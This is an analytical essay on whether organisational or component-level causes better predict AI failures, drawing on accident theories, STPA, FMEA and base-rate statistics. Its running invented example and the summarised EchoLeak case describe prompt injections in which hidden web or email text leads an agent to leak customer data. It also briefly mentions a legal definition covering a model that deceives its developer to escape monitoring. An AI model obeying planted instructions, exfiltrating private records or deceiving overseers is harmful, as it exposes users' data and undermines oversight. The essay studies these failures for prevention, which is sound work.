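# Systemic and proximate causes of AI failures, and which predict them better

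## Proximate causes, systemic causes and prediction

A proximate cause of an artificial intelligence (AI) failure is the error or fault closest in time to the harm, such as a wrong output or a missed detection. A systemic cause is a condition of the organisation, or of the whole system, that makes errors more likely or lets them through, such as rushed testing or a duty assigned to no one. Safety engineers have long argued that systemic causes matter more for understanding an accident. Whether they also predict accidents better is a separate question. It matters for every deployment decision (whether to release, delay, restrict or withdraw a system) because people have to make these decisions before they know the outcome.

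### An invented example

Suppose a furniture retailer's website has a customer-service agent, a language model that can open web pages, look up customer records and send email. A customer asks whether the retailer will match a rival's price and pastes a link. The agent opens the page, which contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to send the customer's record to an outside address. The agent sends the record. Security engineers call this a prompt injection, because the attacker slips instructions into text that the model should only read.

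An investigator can trace the causes back from the email. The last thing to go wrong was that the model treated text on a web page as an instruction. The retailer's software had passed the page to the model without checking it for planted instructions. The agent could also read full customer records and email strangers, neither of which it needed to answer a question about prices. The security team had planned two weeks of tests with hostile web pages, but management had set the launch date ahead of a holiday sale. That left three days, which the team spent on other work. Six weeks before launch, an engineer had filed a ticket warning that the agent obeyed instructions it found on web pages, but nobody was assigned to answer such tickets and it went unanswered.

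*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a very similar case as an illustration and also discusses a real one, EchoLeak. This was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A malicious email with hidden instructions could lead the model to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after researchers reported it. Public advisories leave out the details that would show how and why the agent complied, so the paper names only likely factors: the code around the model did not filter the malicious input or catch the harmful output, an attacker could plant a request in an inbox, and the model either mistook the hidden command for a user's request or recognised it and complied anyway. The paper's account does not include launch dates or testing schedules, which outsiders seldom see.

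The retailer's ticket shows why analysts should go back that far. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, lists weak permissions, inadequate evaluation and incentives to deploy as ways an organisation can make harm possible. It recommends tracing those links before blaming a model or an operator. According to the paper, dividing responsibility can support good checks when roles are clear, but becomes a weakness when no one is responsible for consequential work.

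### Failures, incidents and hazards

An AI system fails when, in use, it does something it should not do or does not do something it should. A system can meet its specification and still fail. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) points out that safety engineers look for harm from systems that meet their specification as well as from systems that depart from it. The retailer's specification may well have allowed the agent to email any address. In that case, the leak was a failure even though the agent broke no written rule.

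A component is one part of a deployed system, such as the model, a filter, a sensor or a human operator. Many hardware components fail at random, so engineers can forecast their failures from measured rates. Khlaaf explains that software failures are instead systematic, meaning that they result from a design flaw and recur until someone changes the design. Machine-learning models add a further difficulty because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn. There is no table of failure rates for the retailer's model, as there might be for a valve, so a forecast has to be based on something else.

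An incident is a failure that caused harm or nearly did, though some definitions exclude near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares current definitions and finds that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm", while the EU AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) require harm that has happened. California's SB 53 falls in between, covering certain kinds of realised harm and also cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The wide definition has a practical advantage for prediction, because grave accidents are rare and near misses supply more cases to learn from. The presentation *Learning From NASA Mishaps* (Chandler, 2007) reports that NASA recorded 920 close calls and 715 mishaps in 2006,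 and that only six of the mishaps belonged to the gravest class.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. At the retailer, the hazard was the combination of untrusted text, private records and outgoing email in one agent. It existed from launch, whether or not the agent ever encountered a malicious page. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* instead defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes many of the near misses that count as incidents under the wider definition.

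### How far back a cause lies

NASA's definitions of proximate and root causes, as given in Chandler's presentation, differ in how far the cause is from the harm. A proximate cause directly produced the outcome, and a root cause is one of several factors that created or contributed to the proximate cause. Under both definitions, removing the cause would have prevented the outcome. Chandler's diagram puts an "intermediate cause" between the two.

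"Systemic cause" is a looser term than "root cause" because it covers any condition that makes errors more likely. Even two full weeks of testing might have missed the retailer's flaw. In that case, NASA would class the shortened testing as a contributing factor, a condition whose removal would not by itself have prevented the outcome.

The difference between proximate and systemic causes is therefore a matter of degree. Someone who starts from the email sees the missing input check as a background condition, while someone who starts from the launch date sees it as a particular fault. Epidemiology has the same difficulty. *Educational note*, a primer on types of causes, points out that tobacco smoke appears to be a risk that belongs to the individual smoker, yet political and economic conditions affect how much people smoke, and the smoke acts on cells and molecules. NASA's figures also depend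 on how far back one counts. Human error was the proximate cause of 24% of its most serious mishaps between 1996 and 2005, but Chandler attributes 57% of them to human error, leaving aside car accidents and natural deaths. The larger figure presumably also includes earlier errors, such as a design mistake that caused a part to break.

Which cause people call the "root" also depends on what they regard as normal. *The role of philosophy of science in Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI)* gives the example of obesity. If diets have changed and genes have not, diet looks like the root cause, but after several generations on a constant diet, genetic variation would look like the root cause instead. Similarly, if the retailer had always tested for two weeks, the cut to three days would stand out. The agent's permission to send email would stand out if the retailer had always tested for three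 days and had only now granted that permission.

Investigators also need a rule for when to stop. By Chandler's definition, root cause analysis should continue until it has identified organisational factors or exhausted the data. This is sensible for someone who wants to repair an organisation, but it means that a well-documented investigation will tend to end with an organisational cause. The number of investigations that end this way is therefore weak evidence that organisational conditions predict failure.

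### Explaining, predicting and preventing

The factor that explains the leak at the retailer may differ from the one that would have predicted it, and from what the retailer could change to prevent another.

A good explanation needs most of the chain of causes. The email was sent because the model obeyed the planted instruction. The permissions explain what the email contained, and the launch date and the unanswered ticket explain why the flaw was still there.

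It is harder to say which kind of cause better predicted the leak. The model's action on the day was no use as a warning, because the harm followed within seconds. But someone could measure the model's tendency to obey planted instructions beforehand, and the engineer who filed the ticket had in effect done so. The best forecast of this particular leak was therefore based on a proximate cause, though an organisational fault kept anyone from acting on it. An outsider who knew only about the shortened testing could have predicted at most that something was more likely to go wrong here than elsewhere, not that a record would leak.

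The easiest way to prevent a leak may be to block email to outside addresses. Yet permission to send such email may predict leaks poorly, if many other companies grant it and never have one. A predictor also need not be a cause. If companies with long queues of unanswered tickets have more incidents, queue length helps predict incidents, but closing every ticket unread would shorten the queue without preventing any. Which cause stands out also depends on what is compared. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, the epidemiologist Michael Marmot imagines villages where children fall ill from dirty water. Comparing families within a village might lead to advice about boiling water, while comparing villages might lead to providing a clean supply.

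Two NASA cases show that a cause can help explain a failure without being much help in predicting one. The experimental aircraft Helios broke up on a test flight in 2003. The investigators, whom Chandler quotes, named schedule pressure and tight budgets among the influences on the decision to fly, but added that nobody considered these pressures unusual. A condition that most projects share may help explain one loss but be of little use in predicting which project will fail next. The plainest warning about Boeing's Starliner capsule was a proximate one, the thruster failures on both uncrewed test flights before astronauts flew in it. But the explanation was systemic. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* reports that investigators said one root cause was NASA's hands-off management of Boeing, which had left the agency without the knowledge to certify the craft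 confidently.

Statistics has its own version of the distinction. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that the power to explain does not imply the power to predict. Part of the trouble is measurement. A theory may concern haste, but a forecast can use only what somebody recorded, such as days of testing. Another part appears in the expected error of a forecast, which for squared errors splits into three terms:

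expected error = Var(Y) + bias² + Var(f̂)

Y is the outcome, and f̂ is the formula estimated from past cases. Var(Y) is the scatter that would remain even with the right formula. Bias comes from assuming the wrong form for the relation between predictor and outcome, and Var(f̂) comes from estimating that relation on a limited sample. Someone seeking an explanation tries mainly to keep the bias small, while a forecaster wants the smallest total of the three and may accept a cruder or even false formula because it varies less from sample to sample. When there are few incidents, a detailed causal account fitted to them could well forecast worse than a short checklist.

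### Base rate, precision and recall

Suppose now that 1,000 companies launch similar agents, and that somebody notes which of them cut their testing short. The counts after a year, invented like the retailer, are these:

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing cut short | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| Testing completed | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how often failures occur in the whole group. If only incidents count as failures, the base rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that fail, here 12 of 200, or 6%. Recall is the share of failing cases that were flagged, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Companies that cut their testing had incidents six times as often as the others (6% against 1%). But 188 of those 200 companies had no incident, and a regulator who stopped every flagged launch would have stopped theirs too.

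Precision is lowest when failures are rare. If only 20 of 10,000 deployments had incidents, and the same flag still caught 60% of them and raised false alarms on about 19% of sound deployments (188 of 980), it would flag 12 deployments with incidents and about 1,900 without. Its precision would drop to about 0.6%.

Smoking is the classic case of a powerful cause that predicts deaths from lung cancer with very high recall but low precision. Marmot reports that in a long-running study of British civil servants, 95% of those who died of lung cancer were smokers. But age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from the disease, because most smokers do not die of it.

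A cause that everybody shares cannot work as a flag. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, showed that when a whole population is equally exposed to a necessary cause of a disease, studies within that population will fail to detect it and will find only what makes some people more susceptible. If all 1,000 companies had rushed their testing, the flag would mark every one of them, and its precision would equal the base rate of 2%. Haste might still be why the rate was 2% rather than 1%. To find out, someone would have to compare these companies with a group that had not rushed.

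Real counts of this kind are hard to find for AI. Public incident databases draw largely on news reports and voluntary submissions, as Ezell and colleagues note, and they leave out deployments without incidents. Even the top row of the table depends on convention. If one model leaks records at forty companies, that could count as one incident or forty, and Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases as an open problem in the field. They describe AI incident analysis as nascent and concerned mostly with causes, whereas aviation and epidemiology already make forecasts.

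### A claim that could turn out false

A retrospective study starts from known outcomes and looks back for causes. If an investigator reads the files on the 20 incidents and finds shortened testing in 12, they can calculate the recall of that sign, but they also need files from companies that had no incident to calculate its precision.

In a prospective study, researchers record the predictor before the outcome is known. They would write down the testing time at all 1,000 companies on launch day, before hindsight could bias the record, and a year later they could fill in the whole table.

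The comparison is between two kinds of predictor, organisational measures and component tests. An organisational measure is a number or rating of how an organisation works, taken before the outcome is known, such as the share of safety warnings answered within a week. A component test measures one part before deployment, for example with a benchmark score, a bug count or a red-team exercise, in which people attack the part to find its weaknesses. Which predictor is better can depend on whether precision or recall matters more. Suppose a red-team exercise flagged only 10 of the 1,000 agents and 5 of those had incidents. Its precision would be 50% and its recall 25%, against 6% and 60% for shortened testing, and which was more useful would depend on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed failure. The ambiguity goes away if both predictors have to flag the same number of deployments,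 because the one that catches more incidents then has both higher precision and higher recall.

Shmueli remarks that people can observe whether a predictive model predicts accurately, while an explanatory model is harder to contradict. To test the claim that systemic causes predict AI failures better than proximate ones, researchers could record organisational measures and component test results for a large group of deployments before launch, then use each kind of information to flag the same number of deployments as most likely to fail. If the claim is true, the group flagged using organisational measures will include more of the deployments that later have incidents. The claim is false if the group flagged using component tests includes as many or more. Even then, using both kinds of information might identify more of these deployments than using component tests alone. This weaker claim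 would be false if adding the organisational measures brought no improvement.

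## Accident theories that place causes in the organisation

Researchers who want to record organisational measures before an AI system launches first have to decide what to look for. Accident researchers have offered several answers since the 1970s, most of them after reading disaster inquiry reports. They agree that the last error before an accident explains little of it, but disagree about the underlying causes and therefore about which organisations or systems should fail most often.

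### Disasters that build up slowly

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, published *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978. Sherwood Jones's *Unpacking the blunt end* credits the book with starting the study of organisational accidents. Turner argued that disasters incubate, often for years. Events contradict what an organisation believes about its hazards, but people overlook them, explain them away or never combine what each of them knows. Eventually something happens that nobody can overlook. If Turner was right, organisations with many unanswered warnings should have more disasters later, and the retailer's queue of tickets would be worth measuring. Turner does not say how long incubation lasts, so his account can at best rank organisations by risk.

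The American sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people can notice a warning sign and gradually stop treating it as one. In 1996 she published a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber O-ring failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. Earlier shuttles had returned safely with damaged O-rings, so engineers and managers began to accept the damage as a normal part of flying. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the lessons of past disasters to AI, recounts that a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but that pressures at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch.

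An analyst could use Vaughan's idea to forecast failures by counting the known anomalies that a company has chosen to tolerate. But the O-ring damage was itself informative evidence about a component. NASA had this proximate warning and misjudged it, much as the retailer left its engineer's ticket unanswered.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described in 1997 how work can become dangerous without anyone dismissing a warning. Workers usually have some freedom in how they do a job. Managers press them to do it more cheaply, and the workers themselves look for easier ways to do it. Each small change seems to work, so people keep it. Over time, these changes move the work towards the limit of what is safe, and few people can see where that limit lies. The act that finally crosses it matters little, because someone else would soon have crossed it anyway.

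*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the best-known accident model, reports that Rasmussen saw people as highly adaptable, often with good results and sometimes with bad ones. Drift is therefore hard to use in a forecast. People get most ordinary work done with shortcuts, so counting shortcuts would flag almost every organisation. A forecaster would also need to know how much safety margin was left.

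### Latent conditions and the Swiss cheese model

The British psychologist James Reason came closer to a testable prediction. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) separates active failures from latent ones. An active failure is an error with an immediate bad effect, usually made by someone at the controls, such as a pilot or train driver. A latent failure is an earlier decision, often made by a designer or manager, whose bad effects stay hidden until they combine with a local trigger. Reason later preferred the term "latent conditions", because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake.

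He compared latent failures to pathogens that live in the body and cause disease only in combination with something else. The more of them a system contains, the more likely an accident should be. He argued that nobody can foresee all the triggers, but that someone with enough access and knowledge can assess the pathogens in advance. He also thought removing them was a better use of effort than preventing particular errors. Poor training, for example, can cause an almost endless variety of errors, most of which nobody could list beforehand.

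Reason said the comparison would be worthless if investigators could identify latent failures only after an accident, and only for the system that had failed. Researchers had to find general indicators of a system's health and show that these correlated with accidents across many kinds of system. The theory that some people are accident-prone served as a warning, because it failed when researchers found that the membership of the group with the most accidents kept changing.

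His own evidence fell short of that standard. He cited an analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984, which listed 387 root causes. People had caused at least 92% of these, but operators had initiated only about 8%. The 8% figure depends on how the causes are sorted. It matches the share that the analysts attributed to failure to follow procedures. Lack of knowledge or training, which had a slightly larger share, seems to have been counted as an organisational cause. The reports also covered only plants where something had gone wrong. A 1983 study by Kjellén was more relevant because it compared safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise alike. Top management's concern with safety distinguished them best, followed by an effective system for safety information.

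The picture that made Reason famous appeared in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors. It shows each defence against an accident as a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes for its weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes line up. If four defences each failed independently once in 100 times, all four would fail together once in 100 million times. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), which defends the model, the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins denies that major accidents are coincidences of this kind. He argues that they happen because defences that should have been in place were not, for reasons that lie in the organisation.

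It is less clear what an assessor should count as a hole. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 study in which Perneger showed the picture, without any text, to health professionals who were comfortable using the model. Only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Two assessors who read the picture differently could give the same hospital quite different scores.

Reason himself came to think that investigators were looking too widely for causes. In 1997 he wrote that they might have come to focus too much on causes remote from the accident in time and place. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, report that he went further at two conferences in 2003. Remote factors, he said, affect many systems alike, and a more exhaustive inquiry will find more of them. He added that only factors closer to the event distinguish accidents from normal conditions.

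This is almost the opposite of the claim that systemic causes predict failures better. The difficulty arises when a remote factor is present everywhere, as with the shared causes of disease that Rose described. But Reason's 1990 prediction was about the number of latent failures in a system, which may well differ between organisations even if none is free of them.

Young and colleagues illustrate the objection with a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a wet runway in Bangkok in 1999. The captain told the first officer to abandon the landing, but about four seconds later he pulled back the thrust levers without saying anything. The aircraft landed too far along the runway and slid on the water. Investigators found gaps in the airline's procedures and training for wet runways. Young and colleagues reply that the captain's act set off the event and went against his training, and that anyone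 who investigates an organisation will find something to improve. Their case is weaker because they also think the captain was almost certainly tired, and the way an airline plans its rosters can cause crew fatigue.

They nevertheless accept Reason's view that finding and removing latent conditions in advance is the best way to make a system safer. Hopkins argues that people can do this without a forecast, by finding conditions without which a past accident would not have happened and changing those they can control. This is a good defence of the model as a guide to prevention, but he gives up the claim that it can predict accidents. Reason made a similar concession in 2006, when he said that no decisive experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model and that he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. His 1990 demand for general indicators is therefore still the part of his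 work that evidence could prove wrong.

### Complexity and tight coupling

The American sociologist Charles Perrow attributed accidents more to a system's design than to its management. He developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory, he identifies the systems at risk by two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody anticipated. It has tight coupling if there is so little slack that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it.

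A dam is tightly coupled but simple, since people can understand what has failed even when they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can replace an absent teacher or reverse a decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that in such a system small failures will sooner or later combine and defeat the safeguards. He called these accidents normal because they are inescapable in such a system, even if they are rare.

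Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three of them had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures on its own. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

An analyst could apply Perrow's theory before any accident by rating systems for complexity and coupling. How well people managed those systems would matter little, because in a pure case of what Perrow calls a system accident, nobody did anything seriously wrong. Pure cases are uncommon, however. Perrow says that the Challenger disaster, the gas leak at Bhopal, the explosion at Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were all avoidable and resulted from large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. Most accidents are like these and involve a preventable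 component failure. Pressure to produce makes such accidents more likely, and it also causes more of the small failures that can combine into a system accident.

### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

Todd La Porte and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous work and rarely have serious accidents, including the American air traffic control system, an electricity company and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. According to Reason's summary, people in these organisations deferred to rank in routine work, but to whoever had the relevant skill when the pace rose. In an emergency, they switched to a rehearsed division of duties. When one air traffic controller had unusually many aircraft on the screen, others would gather round in silence and point at any danger they saw.

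These findings challenge one of Perrow's main arguments. He held that tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion, while complexity requires local control, because only the people on the spot can understand what is happening. He thought an organisation could hardly have both at once, but the carriers' crews seemed to manage by switching between central and local control. If the high-reliability researchers are right, organisations with such habits should have fewer accidents than others that use the same technology.

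Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, compared the two theories in a study of accidents and near misses in the United States' nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, who is a party to the dispute, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Group interests had made training ineffective and often prevented people from learning from accidents. Sagan also argued that backup systems and safety devices can do more harm than good. Yet there has never been an accidental nuclear explosion, which fits both theories, since the high-reliability school would expect a well-run organisation to prevent one and Perrow would expect one to be rare.

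Neither side chose cases that could settle the dispute. Sagan collected things that had gone wrong, while La Porte's group picked organisations with excellent records. Reason describes high-reliability organisations as those with less than their fair share of accidents. If a good record is part of the definition, it cannot also count as a successful prediction. A fair test would be a prospective study of organisations with varied records.

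Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects parts of both positions. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, which she wrote with Dulac and other colleagues, argues that both schools leave important concepts ambiguous and confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, but it can still be unsafe. The retailer's email function worked as specified when it sent the customer's record to an attacker.

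Leveson's own theory, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. Regulators, managers, operators and software each act on the parts of the system below them and need feedback about what those parts are doing. An accident can follow when a necessary control is missing or comes too late, or when someone acts on a false belief about the system. At the retailer, no control limited where the agent could send email, and managers set the launch date without hearing about the engineer's warning. Analysts can look for such gaps using two procedures based on the theory, STPA before an accident and CAST after one.

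Leveson presents STAMP as a break with Reason's Swiss cheese model, which she likens to a row of falling dominoes. Hopkins finds the two approaches very similar. He points out that a falling domino is enough to knock over the next one, whereas in Reason's model the next defence normally holds. Leveson disagrees more deeply with Perrow, whose followers fear that every added control makes a system more complex and so more dangerous. According to Kroll and colleagues, Leveson answers that controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. It is better still to redesign the system so that the hazard cannot arise, which reduces both risk and complexity.

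STAMP does not produce a failure rate. Leveson developed it partly because engineers find it hard to estimate the probabilities of accidents, which she holds cannot be known. An analysis of the retailer's agent could have shown how a record might leak, but not whether a leak was more likely there than at another company.

### Testing the theories on organisations without accidents

Perrow himself described the main weakness of the evidence, which is that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident will blame them, but nobody investigates the plants that had A and B and no accident. Hundreds of chemical plants have had the potential for a disaster like Bhopal, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. The American government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None of them was, because a catastrophe also depends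 on things like the wind and how many people live nearby.

Perrow also gives an example of how knowing the outcome changes a judgement. Shortly before a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, government inspectors declared the plant very safe. After the leak, they returned and called it an accident waiting to happen.

Another problem with normal accident theory is that a system's accident-free record does not count against it. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that however long a system has run without a normal accident, one could still occur. Researchers can get round this by comparing many systems, since complex and tightly coupled ones should have more accidents than the rest, but they then need to measure complexity and coupling. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) reports Hopkins's 1999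 complaint that Perrow's concepts were ill-defined and that he had given no criteria for measuring them.

Frederick Wolf tried to supply the measurements for oil refineries. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) describes his test and notes that there had been very few others since Perrow published the theory in 1984. For his complexity index, Sammarco explains, Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes, with points where operators monitor and control variables such as pressure and temperature. He used the numbers of units, pipes and points, together with knowledge of the processes, to estimate the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials, and more fires and explosions.

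Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases. Wolf concluded that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the technology, since a plant with little money to spare has little slack.

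Wolf's study is better evidence than a collection of disasters, because it compared refineries with different records instead of starting from the ones that had exploded. It supports the idea that a systemic measure can help identify risky sites. But a refinery with more units and pipes also has more places to leak, so complexity may partly reflect size. Many releases presumably came from single faults such as a corroded pipe, which Perrow would not count as system accidents. A p-value of 0.01 means that so strong a relationship would be unlikely to arise by chance, but it does not measure the size of the difference. The study was also retrospective, and did not compare the index with the inspection results or failure rates of individual parts.

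Sammarco later adapted the idea to computer systems, using diagrams of how a system's inputs and outputs depend on one another. In an experiment, 32 people operated simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. Five of the 15 complexity measures correlated with users' judgements, and people found the system less predictable, observable and usable as complexity rose. The results suggest that an analyst can measure some of Perrow's complexity in software from its requirements alone. However, the experiment measured what users thought of the system and did not count accidents.

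### The theories applied to AI

Researchers have since applied these ideas to AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, examines real incidents and argues that understanding them requires looking at the people and institutions around a model, as well as how the model departs from its designers' intentions. Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that tests of components cannot establish that an AI system is safe. They regard robustness, measures of bias and good scores on metrics such as AUC (area under the curve, which measures how well a model tells two classes of cases apart) as necessary. But these all describe the model, and harm depends on how people use it and what it is connected to.

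One of their examples is an algorithm that American health services used to decide which patients needed extra care. It judged how ill patients were by the cost of their past treatment. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illness, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem. Boeing made a similar mistake with a new subsystem in its 737 MAX aircraft. It argued to regulators that the subsystem had worked well in a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed.

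These cases show that a component can pass its tests and still be part of an unsafe system. Although component tests miss some failures, they may still predict failures better than organisational measures such as ratings of a company's management.

Kroll and colleagues list six recurring organisational failings, including permanent haste, incentives that favour growth over safety, and a culture in which nobody wants to hear bad news. They match each with past disasters. The American submarine Scorpion, for example, sank after the navy cut short its overhaul to return it to service sooner. Of these disasters, the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank came closest to being predicted. The bank's own stress test showed that a rise in interest rates could hurt it badly, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later, after rising rates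 forced it to sell bonds at a loss. Here too the warning came from a technical test, and the organisation prevented it from having any effect.

All of this evidence comes from past disasters, chosen because they illustrate the failings. Kroll and colleagues do not count hurried or secretive organisations that had no disaster. They also write that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in the information technology sector. If so, Reason's worry about remote factors applies here too, and only differences in the degree of these preconditions could help predict disasters.

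Past disasters can also be interpreted in very different ways. Kroll and colleagues write that the operators at Chernobyl said they had faithfully followed procedures, and that investigators found no particular component that had failed. Reason describes operators who removed the reactor's defences one after another, and Young and colleagues use the same accident to show how much active errors matter. Each account may be partly right, but a case that can support such different theories is poor evidence for choosing between them.

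Kroll and colleagues call for research linking particular governance practices to real improvements in safety, and note that there is little evidence on whether documenting datasets and models has this effect. They offer site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep their services running, as a precedent. A team agrees in advance on an error budget, the amount of failure it will tolerate, and delays new features if the service exceeds it. This ties an organisational rule to a number that people can check. But the number measures interruptions of service, so it would not show whether a chatbot that is always available gives dangerous advice.

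## Hazard analysis that starts from control

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for use before an accident. Analysts ask how each control in a system could lead to harm, whereas with older methods they ask how each component could fail. Engineers use STPA in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. The two approaches turn up different dangers, but it is less clear that either can forecast which ones will lead to an incident.

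### The four steps of STPA

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) follows the four steps in the standard handbook by Leveson and the engineer John Thomas. The same steps work for the furniture retailer's customer-service agent.

In the first step, analysts name the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them under the worst conditions. At the retailer, one loss is that a stranger obtains a customer's private data, and the matching hazard is that a customer's record goes to an address the customer has not approved. Analysts assume the address belongs to a thief, though the error may do no harm if it belongs to nobody. They then reverse the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the system must not send records to unapproved addresses. Analysts also draw a boundary around what the retailer can influence. Malicious web pages lie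 outside it, so analysts must assume the agent will encounter some.

The second step is to draw the control structure. A controller is a person, team or program that acts on something else and receives feedback about it. A simple version for the retailer has three levels:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Sets the launch date, approves the launch | Summary of test results |
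| Security team | Grants or suspends the agent's access to records and email | Test results, logs of sent email |
| Agent | Looks up records, sends email | Customers' messages, web pages, stored records |

Drawing the structure already reveals one weakness. The engineer's ticket was feedback about the agent, but no controller received it, so it is not in the table.

In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which lead to a hazard in a particular context. They consider four possibilities for every action: the controller fails to take it, takes it when it is harmful, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Here are two of the retailer's control actions:

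| | Agent emails a customer's record | Security team suspends the agent's email |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | No leak | Email stays on after a leak begins |
| Taken when harmful | The record goes to an address the customer has not approved | Customers miss an urgent product recall |
| Wrong time or order | The agent sends the record before checking who is asking | The team acts after hundreds of records have gone |
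| Wrong duration | Does not apply | The team restores email before fixing the flaw |

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) divides a full entry into five parts: the controller, the action, the type of error, the context and the hazard. In one entry for the retailer, the controller would be the agent, the action would be sending a customer's record, and the type of error would be taking an action that should have been withheld. The context would be that the address came from a web page, and the hazard would be that the record reaches an unapproved address.

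The fourth step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. In one scenario, the model mistakes text on a web page for an instruction. In another, management approves the launch because the security team reported no failed tests in its summary but didn't mention that it had never run the tests with hostile pages.

A third scenario involves no attacker and no faulty component. A customer changes the email address on her account at noon because her former husband can read the old one. The account system copies such changes to the agent's database overnight. At three o'clock she asks the agent to email her a copy of her record. The agent uses the address in its database, the email program delivers the message, and her former husband reads it. Every component has met its specification, but the delay between the account system and the agent's database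 left the agent with an outdated belief about where to send the record. Analysts call a controller's beliefs about what it controls its process model. The retailer could remove this danger by updating the agent's database immediately or by having the agent ask the customer to confirm her address.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the procedure for use after an accident. Analysts gather the basic facts, draw the control structure as it was, and examine what each controller contributed to the loss and why. Then they look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback, and recommend changes. At the retailer, they would ask why the model obeyed the page, but also why management thought the agent was ready and why nobody was assigned to read tickets.

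### Methods that start from components

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with a list of components. For each component, engineers write down the ways it could fail, the effects and the likely causes. In a common version they also give each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for its severity (S), how often it occurs (O) and how hard it is to detect before it does harm (D). The product is the risk priority number:

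RPN = S × O × D

Suppose the retailer's engineers score the model's tendency to obey planted instructions 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 7 for detection. The risk priority number is then 9 × 4 × 7 = 252. A page loader that often times out might score 3 × 8 × 2 = 48, so the engineers would deal with the planted instructions first. If a filter that removes hidden text cut the occurrence score for planted instructions to 2, their risk priority number would fall to 126.

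These numbers help engineers decide what to fix first, but they are not probabilities. A failure with scores of 10, 2 and 5 gets the same number as one with scores of 2, 10 and 5, although the first could be a rare catastrophe and the second a frequent nuisance. For a new AI agent, the occurrence score is also largely a guess.

FMEA catches the planted instruction because it involves a fault in one component. It would probably miss the outdated address, since the account system, the agent and the email program all work as specified. It also misses the hurried launch, unless someone treats management as a component.

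A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a feared event back to its causes. Engineers join the causes with AND where all are necessary and with OR where any one is enough. At the retailer, a leak through a planted instruction requires that the agent opens a malicious page AND that the model follows the instruction on it. If 1 in 1,000 conversations involves such a page and the model follows the instruction in 1 in 20 of those, the expected rate is one leak per 20,000 conversations. An agent that handles 100,000 conversations a month would leak about five records in that time.

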